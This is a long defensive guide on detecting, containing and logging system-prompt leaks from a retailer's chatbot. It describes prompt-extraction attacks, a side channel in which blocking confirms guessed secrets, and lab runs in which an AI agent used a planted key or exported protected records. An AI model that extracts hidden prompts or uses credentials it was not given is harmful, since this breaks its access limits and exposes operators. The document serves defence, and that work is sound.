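AdvGuard first sends each message to a small language model trained to recognise extraction attempts, which gives it a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.8, AdvGuard blocks the message. Otherwise, it links the message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if their similarity exceeds a threshold calibrated on 10,000 harmless queries. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds a large cluster of linked messages.

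AdvGuard adds up the similarities within each cluster and uses a statistical test to find any cluster with an unusually high total. Ordinary use also produces high totals, such as when a person asks for ten revisions of the same letter. A second small model, a graph neural network, therefore examines the pattern of links and classifies the cluster as an attack or as ordinary use. If this model finds an attack, AdvGuard refuses all further messages in that session.

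In the main test, Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four published attack methods with harmless queries from five datasets, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard detected between 91.14% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. It took 33 milliseconds per query on average, less than the retailer's model takes to write two tokens. When the researchers placed AdvGuard between two automated attacks and four open models, the score for exact recovery of the prompt never exceeded 0.01. One of those models was GPT-2, from 2019, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

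AdvGuard receives only the queries, not the answers or the system prompt. Its alerts can therefore show that someone tried to extract the system prompt, but not that it leaked, as Nayan and colleagues acknowledge. It also cannot detect a leak that follows an innocent question, and it does not cover hostile instructions in a retrieved document.

Short sessions are another problem, because the cluster analysis starts only when a cluster contains 30 messages. Conversations in the three dialogue datasets that Nayan and colleagues used average between 4 and 13 turns, and a customer asking about a parcel will rarely write more than that. The retailer would therefore depend on the first stage. In one test, that stage detected at least 95% of attack queries on its own, with false positive rates of up to 1.2%. In another test, which used conversational data, it detected 69%, and its false positive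 rate reached 18.3%.

All the test queries were in English. Serpa and colleagues counted 300 successful extractions, including four from models released after their main list closed, and 170 of the 300 involved a language other than English. A retailer that serves customers in several languages would have to test AdvGuard in each of them before relying on it.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer combines overlap and meaning checks in one detector and runs it on every session. The detector catches 95% of real disclosures and has a false positive rate of 0.5%. Both figures are fairly generous assumptions.

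On an average day the detector catches 19 of the 20 disclosures. It also flags 0.5% of the 199,980 harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Only 19 of the 1,019 alerts are therefore real, a precision of 1.9%. Precision is this low because there are roughly 10,000 harmless sessions for every disclosure.

Published test results hide this problem because the tests contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Gakh and Bahsi had 11 malicious prompts for every harmless one. On their data, a tool that flagged everything would have scored 95.6% on F1, a common measure that combines recall (the share of real cases that a detector catches) with precision. They recognised this and chose a measure that gives false alarms much more weight. Attacks make up one in ten of AdvGuard's test cases, which is closer to reality but still 1,000 times the retailer's rate of disclosures. At AdvGuard's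 highest false positive rate, 3.4%, the retailer would get 6,800 false alerts a day even if each customer sent only one message.

Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. In *The Model's Tell* (2026), a simple method for detecting leakage attacks on the model GLM-5.2 reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 but still wrongly flagged 26% to 30% of harmless cases. The study's own detector, LeakGauge, reached 0.97 to 0.99, but an operator would still need to know its false positive rate at their chosen threshold.

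Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but does not eliminate them. Gakh and Bahsi found that Vigil's classifier for incoming messages detected 98.6% of attacks with a false positive rate of 5.0% at one threshold, and 96.8% with a rate of 1.4% at a higher one. On 200,000 harmless messages, the higher threshold would still produce 2,800 false alerts, down from 10,000.

A second check on the flagged sessions works much better. It can be slow and expensive, because it has to handle only about 1,000 sessions instead of 200,000. For example, a judge model could read the whole answer next to the real prompt and list any specific facts that appear in both. Suppose that it keeps 18 of the 19 true alerts and 1% of the false ones:

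| Stage | True alerts | False alerts | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 19 | 1,000 | 1,019 | 1.9% |
| After the second check | 18 | 10 | 28 | 64% |

A small team can read 28 cases in a day. The drawback is one more missed disclosure, so the two stages together catch 18 out of 20 and miss about 730 a year.

This works only if the second check relies on different evidence. Two programs that both measure similarity of meaning will both wrongly flag the same polite replies about late parcels. If the second check kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%, the retailer would have 218 alerts a day with a precision of 8%.

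Matches on the canary or the key should skip the second check, because they are almost never accidental and a match on the key is an urgent, level 4 incident. The retailer can send these matches straight to the person on duty and use the two-stage process for less certain ones.

The retailer will soon know its false positive rate, because nearly every alert from the first detector is false. Recall is much harder to measure, because nobody sees the disclosures the detector misses. Anthropic advises developers to audit outputs regularly, but staff who read 1,000 random sessions would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding any disclosure. The retailer would learn more by planting known disclosures, including paraphrases and single leaked rules, in a test copy of the system and counting how many the detector finds.

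## Ending the session without losing evidence

An alert may arrive while the model is still writing and the customer is preparing another question. The retailer can respond in six main ways, from replacing one answer to switching the assistant off for everyone. Stronger measures prevent more leakage but do more harm when the alert is false, as most alerts from a first detector are.

### Six containment measures

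| Measure | What it stops | What it cannot undo | Who suffers if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold or replace the answer | This answer | Earlier answers | One customer, who gets a delay or a less useful reply |
| Cut the stream | The rest of this answer | Text already on the screen | One customer, who gets half an answer |
| Close the conversation | Further messages in this session | Text the customer has read or copied | One customer, who has to start again |
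| Cancel the login token | Requests from every browser tab that uses the token | The same, and the customer can log in again | One customer, who may lose unsaved work |
| Suspend the account | Everything the account can do | The same, and the customer may open another account | One customer, who may lose access to orders and returns |
| Take the application offline | All disclosures through the assistant | Copies of text that has already leaked | Everyone, at about 8,300 sessions an hour |

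According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when a user seems to be breaking its rules, the company may delay the stream while it runs extra checks. It then either starts the stream or stops the request before any text appears. The retailer could likewise hold back whole answers only for accounts with a recent alert, and keep the normal speed for everyone else.

When a response is cut off mid-stream, the first part stays on the screen. Some applications erase that part too, although the customer may already have copied it. Erasing also annoys honest users. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a user complains that the filter used to stop the response at the offending passage but now deletes all of it, which disrupts creative writing.

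Closing a conversation achieves little if the customer can open another one straight away. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations in its consumer apps, mainly as part of its research on the possible welfare of AI models. The user cannot continue an ended conversation but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and carry on from there, so this feature can end an unpleasant exchange but would not contain a leak.

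A new session can help an attacker, because it clears the history that a session-level detector relies on. Nayan and colleagues say that AdvGuard is not meant to catch attacks spread over several accounts or sessions. The retailer should therefore attach an alert to the customer's account as well as to the session, so that the next session is checked more closely from the start.

A login token is a string that the browser sends with each request to show that the customer has logged in. Cancelling a token may not take effect at once, because for some tokens the server checks only the signature and expiry time. A cancelled token of this kind keeps working until it expires, unless the servers also check a list of cancelled tokens. The retailer needs to know before an incident which kind it uses.

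Suspending an account can punish the wrong person. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a block. In the retailer's case, hostile text on one help page could set off alerts in hundreds of sessions whose customers are victims. A person should read the record before the retailer suspends anyone.

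A suspended user can also easily switch to another account. When OpenAI finds serious misuse, such as planning violence, it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. Doing this to someone who obtained a chatbot's tone rules would be disproportionate.

An operator should look for something smaller to switch off before taking a whole application offline. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, advises operators to choose reversible measures and to stop ongoing harm first. It suggests disabling an agent's tools or making them read-only if the agent is misusing them. The retailer can switch off the refund tool and still let the assistant answer questions about parcels.

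OWASP advises operators to isolate or disable any system prompt that may have leaked. All the retailer's sessions share one prompt, so following this advice literally would shut the assistant down. The retailer can avoid that by keeping ready a reduced prompt that contains only public information and no tools.

### Freeze, copy, close, confirm

Closing a session can destroy the evidence of what happened in it. Many applications delete a session's working data when it ends, including retrieved passages and tool results. The retailer cannot recreate the leak reliably by asking the same question again, because, as CoSAI points out, a model generally gives different outputs even when the input and system prompt are the same. The order of the steps therefore matters:

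1. **Freeze.** The application stops the stream, refuses new messages and starts no new tool calls, but deletes nothing.
2. **Copy.** It writes the context window and related records to separate storage, then checks that the copy is complete.
3. **Close.** It marks the session as ended and cancels any login token that the response covers.
4. **Confirm.** It sends a test request with the old session identifier and expects a refusal.

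Freezing the session stops the attacker from using it, so making the copy does not give them extra time. A context of 5,000 tokens is about 20 kilobytes of text and should take well under a second to copy. If the copy fails, the session can stay frozen until someone fixes the problem. The retailer should not delay replacing a leaked key in the meantime, since a new key does not alter the session's record.

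Confirmation is necessary because a stop command can succeed without ending all of the session's activity. Another server may hold its own copy of the session, or a tool call may still be waiting in a queue. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* warns of a similar gap in its alerts for developers. The "request_paused" field is true when OpenAI has registered a block on a request, but it does not confirm that the model stopped responding.

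Hostile instructions in the live conversation history can influence every later answer, so the operator may have to remove them from the text that the model reads. It can do so safely once it has saved a separate copy for investigators. CoSAI's framework lists "conversation history purging" as a containment measure for assistants with memory, and the same table includes "forensic copies before containment" and a warning not to destroy evidence. This advice can be reconciled if the purging applies to the live history and the evidence requirements apply to the saved copy.

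CoSAI's sample playbook for prompt injection makes it easier to lose evidence because it leaves recording the full event until last. The earlier steps are to suspend the session, have a person review the prompt history, and alert the security team. If the application deletes inactive sessions after 30 minutes and the reviewer takes longer than that to respond, nothing will be left to record. An operator that adapts the playbook should record the event immediately after suspending the session.

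OWASP recommends that operators "flag and quarantine anomalous sessions or completions" (a completion is a single answer from the model). It does not explain how, but freezing a session fits the description, because the customer can no longer use the session and staff can still read it. Quarantining a single answer is less disruptive, because the application withholds only that answer and the conversation can continue.

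### What an attacker can learn from a cut-off

A filter that visibly blocks answers resembling the hidden prompt can help an attacker check guesses. If the assistant repeats a guessed refund limit, the filter blocks the answer only when the figure is right, which confirms the guess. Security researchers call an indirect source of information like this a side channel. It is most useful for values with few possibilities, such as a round sum of money.

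*PromptKeeper* demonstrated the problem on an email assistant whose system prompt set a 100-word limit. When the defence returned nothing for suspected leaks, it blocked guesses at the limit that were close to 100 and let the others through. Changing the detector's threshold did not solve this.

PromptKeeper avoids a visible refusal by answering the question again with a dummy prompt. The dummy prompt has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email test, the assistant then repeated both correct and incorrect guesses, so an attacker could not tell which were correct.

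To decide which answers to replace, PromptKeeper uses the probabilities that the model calculates as it writes. For an answer of *n* tokens, it averages their logarithms:

*M* = (1/*n*) × the sum of log Pr(token | system prompt, question, earlier tokens)

The operator prepares two sets of scores in advance, one from answers written with the system prompt and one from answers written without it. PromptKeeper calculates how typical a new answer's score is of each set and divides the first result by the second. If the ratio is high enough, it treats the answer as a leak. In the main setting, the test is meant to let through no more than 5% of answers that carry information about the prompt. A stricter setting also replaces more useful answers, because they often carry some of this information.

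The researchers tried to extract 79 real system prompts from assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store, using both hostile questions and ordinary ones, such as how the assistant could help. The table shows how similar in meaning the attack's output and the real prompt were on average, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. Identical texts score 100.

| Defence | Hostile questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
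| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Filter that rewrites suspicious questions | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Instruction not to reveal the prompt | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Similarity check, then a new answer without the prompt | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt at all | 73.2 | 83.0 |

The bottom row shows the score when the model has nothing to leak. PromptKeeper matched that score for hostile questions and came within two points of it for ordinary ones. With Mistral 7B, the gap was 0.5 points for hostile questions and 3.3 for ordinary ones. Both models are small, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

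The retailer probably can't run this test on its provider's model, because many commercial services don't reveal the necessary probabilities. It can still use a dummy prompt when one of its own detectors raises an alert, but the dummy should include the public help pages. Without them, the model might invent a returns policy. OWASP's guide describes how a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares.

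A delay can also reveal that the application has replaced an answer, because the retailer's model would need about three more seconds to write a typical reply again. *PromptKeeper* describes a streaming version that checks the partial answer and, if it finds a leak, continues from that point with the dummy prompt instead of starting again. This shortens the delay but does not remove any text the customer has already seen.

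If the customer has received the hidden text in full, the retailer gains little by concealing its response and can close the session openly. Silent replacement is most useful when the application catches the text before the customer sees it.

### How quickly an alert can cut off access

An automatic response can be fast. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested one in November 2026 on a small Google Cloud server running a mock records service. A honeypot, a decoy login that no legitimate user had reason to touch, ran alongside the service. Ghifiardi gave the attacking program a valid access token so only an alert from the honeypot could lead to a refusal.

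The attacker logged in to the honeypot. The gateway, which controlled access to the records, revoked the attacker's access 13 milliseconds after the honeypot logged the event. It refused the attacker's next request for records no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, in which time the retailer's model would write about 15 tokens. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

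This was a single run with no realistic traffic. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds, also in one run. The alert was unusually clear, because using a decoy login is much stronger evidence than writing an answer that resembles a prompt. The retailer could probably revoke access just as quickly, but deciding whether an alert is real will often take longer.

The lab identified each client by its network address. Ghifiardi notes that this can affect innocent users, because a whole office or household may share one address. The retailer should revoke access for the session or login token instead.

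Even a decoy can flag a legitimate user. In another test, an AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a planted one that looked like a leak, and the gateway cut it off. Ghifiardi therefore recommends limited, reversible responses. The lab's revocations lasted 15 minutes.

Revoking access quickly is no substitute for fixing the weakness. In a larger test, an AI agent exported protected records in all 20 runs when a debugging page exposed a real key, and in none of 20 runs after Ghifiardi disabled the page. In a third set of 20 runs, a decoy key replaced the real one, and the gateway revoked access for anyone who used it. The gateway cut off the agent in 19 of those runs, but this could not reduce thefts further because disabling the page had already brought them to zero.

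### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An assistant that uses tools may have started an action that continues after it stops generating text. If the retailer freezes a session just after the model has requested a refund, the request may still be in the application's queue, where the application can safely cancel it. Once the request has gone to the payment system, the application has to check its status there. Sending it again could pay the customer twice, and recording it as failed without checking could make the order record wrong. A unique reference on every refund lets the payment system reject duplicates.

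A freeze can interrupt a task partway through. For example, the payment system may have paid a refund before the application marked the order as refunded, and another employee might then pay it again. The freeze should therefore block new tasks but let the application finish or reverse a transaction already in progress. If the refund looks fraudulent, the application should hold it until a person decides what to do.

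OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* similarly warns that its checks run alongside the agent's work, so an action may be complete before they identify a concern. Stopping the request does not undo earlier actions, and there is no general way to resume the conversation. OpenAI advises whoever is responsible for the task to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. It also tells developers to use the request and response identifiers in an alert to find the affected work in their own records.

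A main agent may start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Closing the main conversation will not necessarily stop them, because each may have its own session and access token. The application should record which agent started which so that it can freeze the whole group. Blocking the sub-agents' access to tools is a useful backup because it works even if one of them keeps running.

Some agents also save notes for later sessions. If the notes contain leaked text or hostile instructions, the problem can return after the retailer has closed the original conversation. CoSAI's playbook for attacks on memory puts the response steps in a better order than the one for prompt injection. It calls for suspending access to the suspect memory, then sending analysts a snapshot and the activity logs, and only then deleting or relabeling the harmful entries.

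### Providers' own blocks and how users appeal

Providers also stop requests, usually for reasons unrelated to an operator's prompt. Claude Fable models run safety checks for misuse in areas such as hacking and biology. When a check blocks a request, Anthropic's consumer apps normally send it to a different Claude model and display a notice. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. If a request tries to extract the model's own reasoning, Anthropic blocks it and doesn't offer another model.

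These notices show users that a check stopped their request, which PromptKeeper is designed to avoid. However, someone the provider has blocked by mistake needs to know about the block to object to it. The retailer can accept a hidden replacement for a single answer, where a false alert does the customer little harm. If it closes a session or suspends an account, it should tell the customer, though it need not reveal which words caused the alert.

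A provider's block can also affect more users than the retailer expects. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a whole organisation's access over suspected cyber misuse if the organisation does not send a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI may be able to block only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The retailer should therefore send a hash of the customer's account number as the identifier with every request. OpenAI's separate checks, which currently target suspicious biological and chemical activity, can block an identifier completely, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock one.

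Users of a provider's own products usually have a way to appeal. According to its help pages, OpenAI includes an appeal link in the email announcing a temporary suspension. If the appeal succeeds, it reverses the action, according to its *Transparency and content moderation*. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. They can also delete the account and, in most cases, export their data.

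An appeal process matters because some bans are overturned. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. In the later period, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. This is not the error rate for all bans, because most banned users did not appeal and those who did probably had stronger cases. The figures also cover every kind of violation.

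In its notice, the retailer could explain that it ended the chat as a precaution and give a reference number and a link to human support. Staff can use the number to find the preserved copy and check whether the customer is right. If the retailer has to suspend a customer, it should block only their access to the assistant and leave their shopping account open, so they can still track parcels and return goods.

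### Choosing a measure for each alert

An attempt that discloses nothing only needs a log entry. For anything more, the retailer can choose its response by the severity level and how certain it is:

| Level | Caught before the customer saw it | Suspected, and perhaps already shown | Confirmed, or upheld by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: harmless wording | Send the answer and log it | Log it and continue | Log it and continue |
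| 2: business rules and tool descriptions | Replace the answer and continue | Continue while the second check runs | Continue, and have a person review it by the next working day |
| 3: access rules that only the prompt enforces | Copy the context, replace the answer and require approval for refunds in this session | Freeze and copy, then reopen if the second check finds nothing | Copy, close and confirm; switch off the refund tool for everyone and call the engineer on duty |
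| 4: live credentials or another person's data | Copy the context and replace the answer; replace any key the same day | Freeze and copy; replace the key if the suspicion is well founded; reopen if the second check finds nothing | Copy, close, cancel the login token and confirm; call the security lead and replace the key at once, or bring in whoever is responsible for privacy |

Freezing the session gives the second check a few seconds to run. About 1,000 innocent customers a day might notice a pause, but only about 10 would lose their conversation. If the retailer closed every session at the first alert, all 1,000 would be cut off. A person should decide whether to suspend an account or order a full shutdown, and should consider a shutdown only if serious disclosures continue across many sessions and switching off one tool does not stop the harm.

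Once the key is out of the prompt and software enforces the refund limit, the retailer no longer has to close a session just because its prompt has leaked. It would use the strongest responses mainly when an answer contains another customer's data.

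## What to record from the context window

The copy the retailer makes before closing a session is useful as evidence only if it contains what the model read. Many support systems already save a chat transcript, but the transcript leaves out the hidden context, which may have leaked and may also contain the reason for the leak.

### Why staff cannot rebuild the context later

Staff may get a different answer if they repeat the customer's question later, so CoSAI considers the raw output essential evidence, along with the system prompt, the user's messages and each request's settings.

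Long conversations are even harder to rebuild. To save money or stay within the model's context limit, many applications drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose that after 40 messages the retailer's application has replaced the first 30 with a 200-token summary. The model read the summary instead of those 30 messages before its latest answer, but the transcript contains all 40 messages and no summary. A reviewer couldn't tell from the transcript whether a hostile instruction had survived in the summary.

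Retrieved documents change too. If the retailer edits its returns policy on Tuesday, an investigator who opens the page on Wednesday will not see the passage that the model read on Monday. Someone who planted hostile text on a page can also remove it afterwards.

The application should save each complete request as it sends it to the model. Each request repeats most of the previous one, so the application can save the first in full and then only the additions, saving a new full copy whenever it shortens the conversation history. The saved record may still be slightly incomplete, because the model provider can add its own instructions, for example about how to call tools.

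### The fields of the record

CoSAI lists ten kinds of telemetry (data that a running system reports about itself) and twelve attributes to log. Some of them, such as measures of how a model's behaviour drifts over months, are of little use after a leak. Others are essential, including the time, the identity of the user, the full input and output, the retrieved documents and the tool calls. The list of attributes does not include the prompt version, although CoSAI asks for it elsewhere in the framework. It also has no separate entry for the text that reached the user. A record for prompt disclosures needs both:

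| Field | What an investigator can establish with it |
|---|---|
| Time of each step | The order of events, and how long the hidden text was visible |
| Account, session and request identifiers | Who received the answer, and which other records belong to the same case |
| System prompt version and fingerprint | Which instructions were in force, and whether a reported leak is genuine |
| Full input | What the model read, including summaries and hostile text |
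| Raw output | What the model wrote before any filter changed it |
| Model version and settings | Whether the leak began with a new model or a changed setting |
| Retrieved documents | Whether a passage caused the leak, or was itself confidential |
| Tool calls and results | What the assistant did, and whose data it handled |
| Detector scores and thresholds | Why the alert occurred, or why it didn't |
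| Text delivered | Whether a disclosure took place, and how serious it is |
| Containment actions | What the retailer stopped, when, and on whose decision |

The raw output and the delivered text differ whenever a filter replaces an answer or cuts the stream. If the retailer keeps only the raw output, it may mistake a leak it stopped in time for a disclosure. If it keeps only the delivered text, it won't know that the model copied the prompt. The application can record what it sent to the customer's browser, and the web server's log gives an independent check on how much data went out.

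The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises operators to log each tool call's parameters, its target system, whether a person approved it, and how much data it returned. The amount of data is useful even when the result itself is too sensitive to keep. If an order lookup normally returns 2 kilobytes and one call returns 400, that result probably contains other customers' orders.

### Storing the prompt once

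Every request contains the same 1,200-token system prompt, so the retailer can store the prompt once and refer to it in each record by a version number and a fingerprint (a hash of the prompt's text). At about four bytes a token, this saves roughly 960 megabytes a day across 200,000 sessions, even if each session would have stored only one copy. More importantly, it keeps the API key out of 200,000 new log entries a day.

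The version number shows which text staff meant to use, but the application may send different text if an engineer edits the live prompt during an emergency and forgets to raise the number. To ensure the fingerprint identifies the text that was sent, the application should calculate it from the prompt in the request rather than copy it from a settings file.

Some prompts contain details that vary between sessions, such as the date or the customer's name. A fingerprint of the full prompt would change with them and match nothing in the archive, so the application should fingerprint the fixed template and save the inserted values separately.

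*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends versioning to retrieval indexes, tool descriptions and safety policies, and calls for each change to be tied to a person and a time. Its example is an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which model and prompt template served that customer, who approved them and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The bank had used a software switch to release the assistant to only some users, so two customers could have received different versions at the same moment, and the time of a conversation would not be enough to identify the prompt. The retailer avoids this problem by recording the version with every request.

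The archive of old prompts is itself sensitive. Before saving a version that contains the API key, the retailer should replace the key with a reference to it. Otherwise, the archive will hold every key that anyone left in a prompt.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Operators can take the names for some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the data software reports about its own operation. It organises much of this data into spans, each describing one operation, such as a request to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the conversation identifier, the system instructions, the input and output messages, the tool calls and their results, and the retrieved documents. It has separate fields for the model the application requested and the model that answered, since a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" can be answered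 by a specific dated version.

An operator that installs this software and changes nothing will have no text to investigate. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells software makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Operators have three options:

1. Record no content, which is the default.
2. Record the content in the spans themselves, which suits a test environment or a system whose telemetry storage meets privacy rules.
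3. Store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the span.

OpenTelemetry recommends the third option for live services with sensitive data or a large volume of telemetry, because the operator can then set separate access rules for the content. An engineer investigating slow answers could see that a request took four seconds but could not read what the customer wrote.

The third option can also preserve content that sampling would discard. Many operators keep only a random share of their spans to save money, and a retailer that kept one in ten would lose, on average, 18 of its 20 daily disclosures. OpenTelemetry describes a hook, a piece of the operator's own code that receives the content and uploads it, and says it should run whether or not the system keeps the span.

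The conventions leave several gaps in the evidence. They allow software to shorten messages. For each retrieved document they specify only an identifier and a relevance score, which are of little use once the document has changed. They have a field for a prompt's name but none for its version. The output field holds what the model returned, so the retailer has to add a field for what the customer received.

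OpenTelemetry has since moved these conventions to their own repository. According to TrueFoundry, a software vendor, the repository still has "Development" status and capturing content is still optional. The retailer should note which version of the conventions each record follows, because field names may change between the incident and the investigation.

### How much to capture

An operator can keep only metadata, an excerpt around each alert, the full context of flagged sessions, or the full context of every session. Metadata means every field except the text, and the other three options also include it for all sessions. The volumes in the table assume a full context of 5,000 tokens (20 kilobytes), an excerpt of 500 tokens, and the first detector's 1,019 alerts a day.

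| | Metadata only | Excerpt around the alert | Full context of flagged sessions | Full context of every session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which account received the answer, and under which prompt version? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which hidden lines reached the customer? | No | Usually | Yes, if flagged | Yes |
| Did an earlier message or a retrieved page cause the leak? | No | Rarely | Yes, if flagged | Yes |
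| Is an outside report about an unflagged session true? | No | No | No | Yes |
| How many disclosures did the detectors miss? | No | No | No | Partly, by running better detectors on old sessions |
| Text stored per day | None | 2 MB | 20 MB | 4 GB |

The token count in the metadata still limits how much of the prompt an answer could have leaked word for word. A 60-token answer, for example, cannot contain a full 1,200-token prompt. When full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests keeping a hash of the text with the metadata, or a redacted copy. With a hash of the answer, staff can confirm that a text someone sends them is exactly what the assistant wrote. However, changing even one space produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the leaked lines from the hash.

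An excerpt is enough when the customer asked for the prompt and the model printed it in the next answer. In harder cases, the cause may be a question 15 messages earlier or a sentence in a help page, and the excerpt probably won't include it.

Most operators should record metadata for all sessions and the full context of flagged ones. The retailer should copy the context at the first alert, because the second check wrongly discards about one true case a day. The application also has to hold every session's context until the slower checks finish. If one account keeps causing alerts, the retailer can temporarily save all of that account's sessions in full.

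Under this choice, the retailer will have no text from the sessions where the first detector misses a disclosure, which happens about once a day. If a journalist publishes an answer from one of them, staff can compare it with the archived prompt and confirm that the lines are genuine, but they may never learn how the customer obtained them. Keeping everything would solve this, and 4 gigabytes a day is cheap to store, but the strongest objection is that someone may one day read it all.

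### Logs as a second leak

A log that contains the system prompt can leak it even if the model never outputs it. Pan, in *The Debug Logger That Put Your System Prompt in a Customer-Readable Audit*, describes how this could happen at a company that sells software to other businesses. Engineers add the prompt to a log to see which version was live during a fault. Months later, another team lets customers download more log fields for their own auditors, including the prompt. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but no reviewer considers the two together.

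The scenario is hypothetical but plausible, and redaction software, the usual safeguard, would not prevent it. The software looks for text with a recognisable form, such as an email address or a card number, and a system prompt looks like ordinary product text. The retailer's leak detectors would also miss it, because they search the assistant's answers and not its logs. Pan recommends that engineers label a field as sensitive when they create it, and that every later system hide any field without a label.

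Operators have also left real chat logs open to anyone. In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) describes finding three databases, without passwords or encryption, that held 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business. The records included 2.1 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings of calls, with customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The owner closed the databases the day after Fowler reported them, but Fowler could not tell how long they had been open or whether anyone else had found them. His *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* includes a log entry that reveals some of the chatbot's internal logic. He warns that such logs can reveal system prompts, though he does not say that these logs contained one.

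The retailer would collect 2.1 million sessions in less than 11 days if it kept every one in full. If it kept only the 1,019 sessions flagged each day, collecting that many would take more than five years.

Similar cases are common enough that an operator should plan for one. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the AI platform 302.ai exposed more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, although nobody confirmed malicious access. Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026) says the exposed files included business documents. In another case, a tool for viewing the logs exposed them. According to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*, anyone with a Gmail account could log in to a web console and read children's conversations with Bondu's stuffed toys.

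Vendors may also hold copies, because many operators send their records to a hosted tracing service, where engineers can search them. tianpan.co (2026) calls every such service a "soft target" because it holds full prompts, answers and tool parameters. In May 2026 Braintrust, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, discovered that hackers had entered one of its cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the account probably gave them access to the keys Braintrust's customers use for AI models. The case shows that attackers target such vendors, but not that traces leak secrets, since customers had stored those keys there on purpose.

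Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, gathered stronger evidence between July and November 2026, when a team there sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained decoy credentials or addresses that existed nowhere else, so any use of one showed that somebody had read the prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches at providers, stolen prompts and ignored requests for zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep a prompt after processing it. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew about the intruders until the company told them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, removed three providers from its platform in response.

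The retailer can use the same method to detect leaks from its own records. If it plants a different decoy key in the records it shares with each vendor, any attempt to use a decoy key identifies the vendor whose copy leaked. It should also send vendors only metadata where possible, keep saved contexts in a separate store that few staff can open, and log each time someone reads a saved context.

The application should remove live secrets before it writes a record. It can replace the API key with a marker that contains a hash of the key, so staff can tell which key leaked without being able to use it. A plain hash is safe for a key of 40 random characters, which nobody can guess, but not for an account number, because a computer can quickly hash every possible number and look for a match. For short values, the retailer should use a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that only the retailer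 knows.

Customers also type passwords and card numbers into chats. Pattern searches will catch most card numbers but few passwords, so some secrets will remain in the record. CoSAI adds that operators should track whether user inputs enter later training data. If the retailer trains a model on old chats, it should leave out the flagged sessions, or the new model might learn the leaked text.

### A completed record

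In this invented case, a customer asks why the assistant will not refund a damaged lamp in full. The model answers by copying part of its instructions, including the refund limit and the API key, which is 40 characters (24 tokens) long. As the answer arrives, the application holds back the latest 16 tokens and searches for the complete key.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026; request sent at 14:32:07, stream stopped at 14:32:10 (UTC) |
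| Identifiers | Account c91f07ab (keyed hash); session 88213; request 3 |
| System prompt | Version 47, fingerprint b81e40d2 |
| Full input | 3,000 tokens: system prompt (1,200, by reference), conversation (640), order lookup (410), help passage (750) |
| Raw output | 120 tokens: an apology, the refund limit, part of a tool description, and [API key, fingerprint 3f9a1c07] |
| Model and settings | example-model-2026-11-04, as returned by the provider; temperature (a setting for how varied the answers are) 0.3 |
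| Retrieved documents | Returns page, revision of 28 November; full passage saved |
| Tool calls | One order lookup, for an order on this account; no refund requested |
| Detector results | Key search: match at token 120. Canary: no match. Longest run shared with the prompt: 38 words (threshold 15) |
| Text delivered | First 104 tokens, including the refund limit and the first 13 characters of the key (masked here) |
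| Containment | 14:32:10 session frozen; 14:32:11 copy checked; 14:32:12 session closed and old identifier refused; 14:34 refund tool switched off and engineer called; 15:10 key 3f9a1c07 replaced |

The delivered text shows that the customer received the refund limit but only 13 of the key's 40 characters, and nobody could guess the other 27. This is therefore a level 3 disclosure, though the raw output alone would suggest level 4. The retailer was still right to replace the key, since the provider already held it in full.

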